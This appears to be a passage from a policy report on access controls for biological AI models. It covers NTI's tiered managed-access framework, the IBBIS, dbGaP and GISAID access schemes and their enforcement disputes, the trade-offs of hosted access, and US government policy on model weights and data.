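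Until someone does this, the disagreement is partly about who should have to prove their case. Supporters of restriction argue that developers should be cautious because they cannot recall weights once they are released. Critics reply that restrictions certainly hinder research, while their benefits are guesses. Both arguments are reasonable, but the supporters' argument is strongest for a new and unusually capable model and weakens as equivalent models become public.

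### Costs to legitimate users

The costs are easier to describe than to count, because researchers seldom report the projects that they did not start.

The restrictions usually cost companies money, since they can pay for hosted access, use an open replacement or help build one. The teams that trained replacements for AlphaFold 3 might otherwise have spent some of that effort on other problems, although their models have features that AlphaFold 3 lacks.

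A restriction can also deprive other people of what users would have built. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model. Of these, 58 are based on ESM-2, which Meta released under the MIT licence. The next most popular base model has 15. The licence may not be the main reason for ESM-2's popularity, since the model is good, comes in several sizes and has been available since 2022. But under AlphaFold 3's rule against sharing modified weights outside the user's organisation, the developers of those 58 models could not have published their weights.

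Some safety research depends on developers publishing their model designs. Maiwald and colleagues used the published ESM-2 design and a public protein database to test how well data exclusion works. Outsiders could not have run the same experiment on a model whose developer published only results.

Independent researchers may be unable to get the access they need, even if they can pay, when a form requires an employer and the hosted version does not do what they need. Neither survey includes a count of these researchers. They are probably few compared with university scientists, but gated access comes closest to a complete ban for them.

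Restrictions by country affect more people. The 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries, and the 57 advanced ones from 24. In Epoch AI's database, 249 of the 865 models with developer information (29%) involved organisations from more than one country, and Epoch AI thinks the true share is higher. Each organisation in such a project has to ask Google separately for the AlphaFold 3 weights. AlphaGenome's terms exclude anyone in a country under a US embargo, whatever they are researching. Scientists have evaded Anthropic's regional limits, which suggests that there is demand in excluded places, though the reports do not say what they wanted to do.

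The restrictions also hinder some work on defence against disease. The National Academies committee expected biological AI tools to improve outbreak detection and speed up the development of vaccines and antibodies. Data exclusion weakens a model on the viruses that vaccine researchers study, even for researchers with a good reason to use it. A non-commercial licence excludes the companies that would have to develop and make the vaccine.

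Whether these burdens are justified depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a very small reduction in its likelihood could justify a lot of paperwork. Users might reasonably accept a three-day wait for access if the request form prevented one such pandemic in a thousand years.

That argument can justify a gate that checks for misuse, but not every restriction on the same model. Excluding drug companies has a large downside and little bearing on whether an attacker gets the weights. A developer who wants to prevent misuse could keep the gate and drop the commercial restriction, which would lose revenue but almost none of the protection.

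Guerra accepts that restricting public tools and data could slow science, and favours tiered access to the most sensitive datasets for legitimate scientists. The National Academies committee wanted to avoid hindering research unnecessarily, and stressed the difference between what a tool can do and what its user intends. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government watches for particular datasets and capabilities and acts when they appear. For example, if researchers assembled a large dataset linking viral sequences to the spread of disease, the government would assess the models people could train on it.

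Under that approach, most biological models would stay open, and developers would restrict a model only after testing it and finding a reason to. They would have to test far more often than they do now. Epoch AI found that only 2.3% of the models in its database had any reported risk-related evaluation, and 68% of those were frontier language models.

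## Access conditions designed for biosecurity

When tests show that a model could help someone cause harm, its developer has to decide who may still use it and how to check them. Unlike Google's terms for AlphaFold 3, rules written to prevent that harm would admit a drug company that could identify itself and explain why it needed the model, and might refuse a university employee who could not. They would also leave most models unrestricted.

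*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the non-profit NTI, proposes managed access, meaning gated access with checks that become stricter as the tool's risk increases. It also proposes stricter requirements for downloading a whole model than for only sending it requests. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop.

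### How NTI grades risk

Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four levels. To grade a tool, the developer compares it with a list of harmful scenarios for its type, which they adapted from the Global Risk Index. Three other features can raise the level:

- The developer trained or tested the model on new experimental data instead of public data.
- The model can produce working designs that are very unlike anything in nature.
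- The model works across many kinds of organism.

Data on pathogens is scarce, so a model trained on new pathogen data may be able to do things that no open substitute can.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
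| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

AlphaFold 3 closely resembles the level 1 example in NTI's plan, so under that plan anyone could probably download it, including the drug companies that Google excludes. The small ESM3 model looks more like level 2, but people can now download it without giving their names. Biohub could reply that EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data, which might justify a lower level.

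The grading leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established method, and that a good assessment requires knowledge of weapons development and likely attackers, which few model developers have. In their case studies, organisations often made these decisions ad hoc. A developer that wants to publish openly also has an incentive to put its model in level 1.

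### How NTI would check users

At level 2, the developer automatically checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in the tool. A university email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation is enough. An independent researcher could therefore pass, whereas Google's form for AlphaFold 3 requires an organisation.

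At level 3, the developer confirms the person's identity with a call or a government document and looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference attendance or an employer with a relevant mission. At level 4, the developer also checks the project, for example by reading the grant documents or contacting someone else at the institution who knows about the work. The developer doesn't check at either level whether the user hopes to make money.

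Carter and Butchello based the checks on those used by companies that make synthetic DNA. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval, which goes further than NTI's highest level. They accept a lower standard for models because a model supplies only information, but suggest extra oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

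Users of a level 2 model may share it with other identifiable, legitimate users, but nobody may share a level 3 or 4 model. For these models, the developer could require a signed agreement instead of a click-through one, or keep the weights on a protected machine where users can work with them but not copy them.

Either the developer or a shared platform could carry out the checks. A research funder that ran a platform would already know many of its users and their projects. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools.

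### Sensitive data at IBBIS

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, applies similar checks to data and code from a paper that Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers had tested whether DNA companies' screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They found weaknesses and delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted improvements. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the work, but someone could also have misused them.

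According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews each request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

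The IBBIS scheme gives more weight to reviewing the user's purpose than to any of the other five functions of a gate. Google's form for AlphaFold 3 leaves out this review. IBBIS can release material openly once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft, where the project began, gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently.

*Science* accepted the arrangement as a condition of publication that still allowed replication. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. The announcement gives no figures on approvals or refusals, and the scheme serves a small group of specialists. A popular protein model might attract thousands of requests, and few developers could pay experts to read them all.

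### Human genetic data

Controlled access to human genetic data has been in use for much longer. The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds data from people who took part in medical studies. Its rules protect participants' privacy and uphold the terms of their consent. Outside applicants generally must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists and have their institution's approval. A committee checks whether the proposed research fits what the participants agreed to, and users must reapply every year.

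By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some of the violations were mistakes by the people who submitted data or errors in NIH's own systems.

*Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, lists another 40 confirmed violations across NIH's genomic repositories between July 2018 and May 2024. In ten cases, researchers did not cite the database. Seven involved research outside the approved request, seven were security breaches, and three involved access by unapproved people. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often did not penalise researchers who reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem, which is sensible because the agency depends on such reports.

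The true number of violations is probably higher. GAO found that NIH does not proactively audit whether users meet its security requirements. It learns of violations from users' own reports, annual reviews and whistleblowers, so a user who carefully hid a violation could easily escape notice.

The best-documented case began in 2018, when Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, requested data on about 9,500 children. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) reports that Pesta's proposal was about differences between men and women. But his collaborators wanted to study race and intelligence, and one of them had called the stated topic "a sneaky way" to get the data.

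In September 2019 NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data. About a year later, while still investigating him, it approved his request for data from a second study, which covered more than 11,000 children. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and the university dismissed him in 2022. According to Midpage's summary of his lawsuit, *Pesta v. Cleveland State University* (2024), NIH and the university both found that he had broken the data agreements. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

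The suspension did not recover the data. Pesta told the university that he had destroyed his copy, but he could not say for certain whether a collaborator had made another. The group has used data from the second study in at least 16 papers, according to McIntire. In 2024 a researcher in China also obtained that study's data by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH says it has since made changes to prevent this, and users of the data must now complete training and pass a test.

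The committee in the Pesta case had reviewed the applicant's purpose, but it could judge that purpose only from what he wrote. Someone planning a biological attack would have an even stronger reason to lie, and would not publish papers that revealed the lie. Checking with a colleague, as NTI proposes for level 4, would make lying harder unless the colleague were involved.

Records do help with honest users. When NIH found that a dataset included data from someone who had withdrawn from a study, it asked the 49 users who had downloaded the dataset to destroy their copies and confirmed that they did, according to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018).

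### Virus sequences at GISAID

GISAID, originally a database of influenza viruses, became the main place to share coronavirus sequences during the pandemic. Users register with their real identity and accept terms that protect the laboratories contributing data. GISAID says it treats all users equally, whatever their scientific credentials. It is easier to join than dbGaP, but enforcement of its terms has caused more public disputes.

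In March 2023, GISAID (2023) told a group of scientists by email that it had suspended their access while it investigated complaints about their use of certain data. GISAID later told Science Chronicle (2025) that the scientists had published a report after being warned that doing so would break its terms.

A larger dispute concerns the data feeds that GISAID gave to people who ran public websites tracking the virus. GISAID reports in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) that it ended four of these feeds but let the users keep their ordinary access. One user had shared his credentials and data with people who had not accepted the terms. Another ran a site that let anonymous visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses. If GISAID's account is accurate, both defeated the purpose of identified access.

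The other two cases look less serious. One website had gone without updates for long periods while its developer kept downloading data. GISAID (2026) checked one 37-day gap against its access logs. The fourth feed went to Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve. GISAID says it ended that feed because people had mostly stopped downloading the regional data packages that Nextstrain produced.

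In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, Bedford and Neher (2026) reply that the packages were only a by-product of Nextstrain's work. GISAID says it offered to produce the data for Nextstrain's 56 evolutionary trees itself and that the developer never followed up. Nextstrain (2025) had asked why it could not have the same file that other websites received.

Nextstrain last updated its GISAID-based analyses on 1 October 2025 and has put them on hold indefinitely, but it still publishes analyses of openly available sequences. Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) argues that losing such services makes it harder for volunteers and scientists to spot new variants.

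During the pandemic, a dozen scientists were already describing problems with access to GISAID in Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. One had lost access to convenient bulk files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, when the database held more than 700,000. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* reports criticism that GISAID blocks users capriciously, and warns that a similar interruption early in the next pandemic would be devastating.

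GISAID has an appeal process, and its Compliance Board upheld the decision against the developer of the outdated website. But the board is part of the organisation that made the decision. A gatekeeper for biological models would probably earn more trust if it published its grounds for removing access, gave advance notice except in emergencies, and allowed appeals to someone independent.

### Costs, delays and unfair refusals

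Managed access costs money that small laboratories may not have. In NTI's case studies, smaller organisations mentioned the cost of cloud computing, legal services and staff time to check users. One unnamed organisation, whose project closely matches the IBBIS scheme, expected to spend time on every applicant. American national laboratories reported few difficulties of this kind because they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff. Without these resources, a small academic group might release its model without checks or not release it at all.

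Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting and shared platforms, and to support standard licences that developers could reuse. They expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, so most developers would avoid the expense under their plan. But their interviewees expected a shared platform to be expensive to set up and maintain.

Access reviews can delay research. In an older NIH consultation, one respondent said that several committees handled requests within one to three business days, but that cancer researchers had recently been waiting two months. A two-month wait could use up most of a student's summer project. The respondent suggested temporary access, which would suit low-risk renewals better than a first request for a dangerous model.

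Checks on legitimacy also tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees were particularly concerned about scientists in poorer countries and at new organisations. The plan therefore allows several kinds of evidence, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated system to decide. This flexibility helps unusual but honest applicants, but it also gives dishonest applicants more ways to pass the checks, and two reviewers may reach different decisions about the same person.

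In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from people in "countries of concern", which the US government defines as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Until then, the committees had approved requests from these countries at about the same rate as everyone else's, around 78%. GAO reports that none of the 40 violations involved these countries. NIH said that it had doubts about some applicants' identities, and that it could not practically review more than 2,500 such requests a year. The rule is easy to apply, but it excludes honest scientists along with anyone dangerous.

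Reviewers can also refuse people because they dislike the subject of the research. *National Institutes of Health violates academic freedom* (2022), a guest essay on the biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True, complains that NIH denied data to researchers studying intelligence, education and health because it considered the work "stigmatizing". Geneticists angered by the Pesta case also object to how NIH judges which research is harmful, but they think it was too trusting.

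A biosecurity committee could avoid some of this by considering only whether a project might help someone cause physical harm, and leaving others to judge its scientific or social value. The committee would still face hard cases, such as vaccine research on deadly viruses. Publishing its refusal rate and the reasons for its refusals would at least let outsiders see whether it treated similar applicants alike.

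### What hosting solves and what it makes worse

The hardest problem for any scheme that lets approved users download a model is preventing further copying. API access largely solves this for the weights, because users never receive a file they could pass on. NIH uses a similar arrangement for *All of Us*, a research programme that aims to enrol at least a million Americans. According to GAO, researchers must analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform, which sends an alert if somebody moves a large amount of data. The programme also carries out random audits.

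The host of a biological model can also watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests, and ask heavy users for more proof of identity. NTI therefore accepts lighter checks for API users at levels 2 to 4. Hosting can help poorer laboratories, since they don't need expensive chips or specialist programmers to run the model. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data without receiving the weights.

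However, hosting gives the gatekeeper more power. In a dispute, the host can immediately cut off a laboratory that could have kept working if it had downloaded the model. Nextstrain's analyses similarly stopped when its feed did. The host may also learn what each laboratory is working on. One of NTI's interviewees said some scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if their research interests became known. Foreign scientists may be reluctant to use a platform run by the American government.

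Hosting also makes it harder for other scientists to check a model. Carter and Butchello describe an American national laboratory that runs its own epidemic model for government agencies and briefs them on the results. The laboratory does not share the model, but heavy computing needs limit how often it can run the model, and few journals will publish work based on it. Carter and Butchello suggest that platforms give full access to people who need it for peer review.

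Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that software cannot yet reliably predict what a protein will do, so filters that screen requests may miss a new threat. They propose three tiers of checks modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks use against money laundering. This would shift some of the work from judging sequences to judging people, but the Pesta case and the faked affiliation show that mistakes are likely there too.

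### Trusted access for verified researchers

Under a trusted-access programme, the host blocks sensitive requests by default and lifts the block for researchers it has checked. Biohub's platform works this way, and a review may take up to 30 days, according to its *Request for Research Access*. Other users can start without a review, which is much less disruptive than vetting everyone. But a vaccine laboratory responding to an outbreak probably could not wait a month, so it would need to apply in advance or have an emergency route.

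Such programmes can fail by refusing too much as well as too little. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a test for both errors, with 542 questions written by 15 experts. An AI model should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone, because they cover the most dangerous information, and should answer another 149 only for verified researchers.

A developer could use the test to find out whether verification gives scientists the help they need. The test works for models that answer written questions, such as chatbots, but a protein model that receives only a sequence would need a different one.

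### Government policy

The US government considered restricting weights before most of these schemes existed. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, a threshold the largest ESM3 model exceeded. The order did not prohibit publishing weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The order also led to a July 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor risks and be ready to act if they grew. The report dealt with general "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters, so most biological models were too small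 to count.

The research policy of July 2026 mostly does not regulate computational work, and several recent proposals focus on data instead of weights. In April 2026, a memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) called for federal managed-access infrastructure that would make most biological data easier to use while protecting the sensitive part.

NIH has drafted a new policy on controlled-access data and published the responses it received between December 2025 and March 2026 in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). A separate proposal would sort biological data into five biosecurity levels. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, treats grading data as complementary to NTI's grading of tools.

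One of NTI's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of the data used to train them, and published data and code can let others rebuild a restricted model. A government that wanted to control the few most dangerous models would therefore need rules for both the models and their training data, in force before the data became public.
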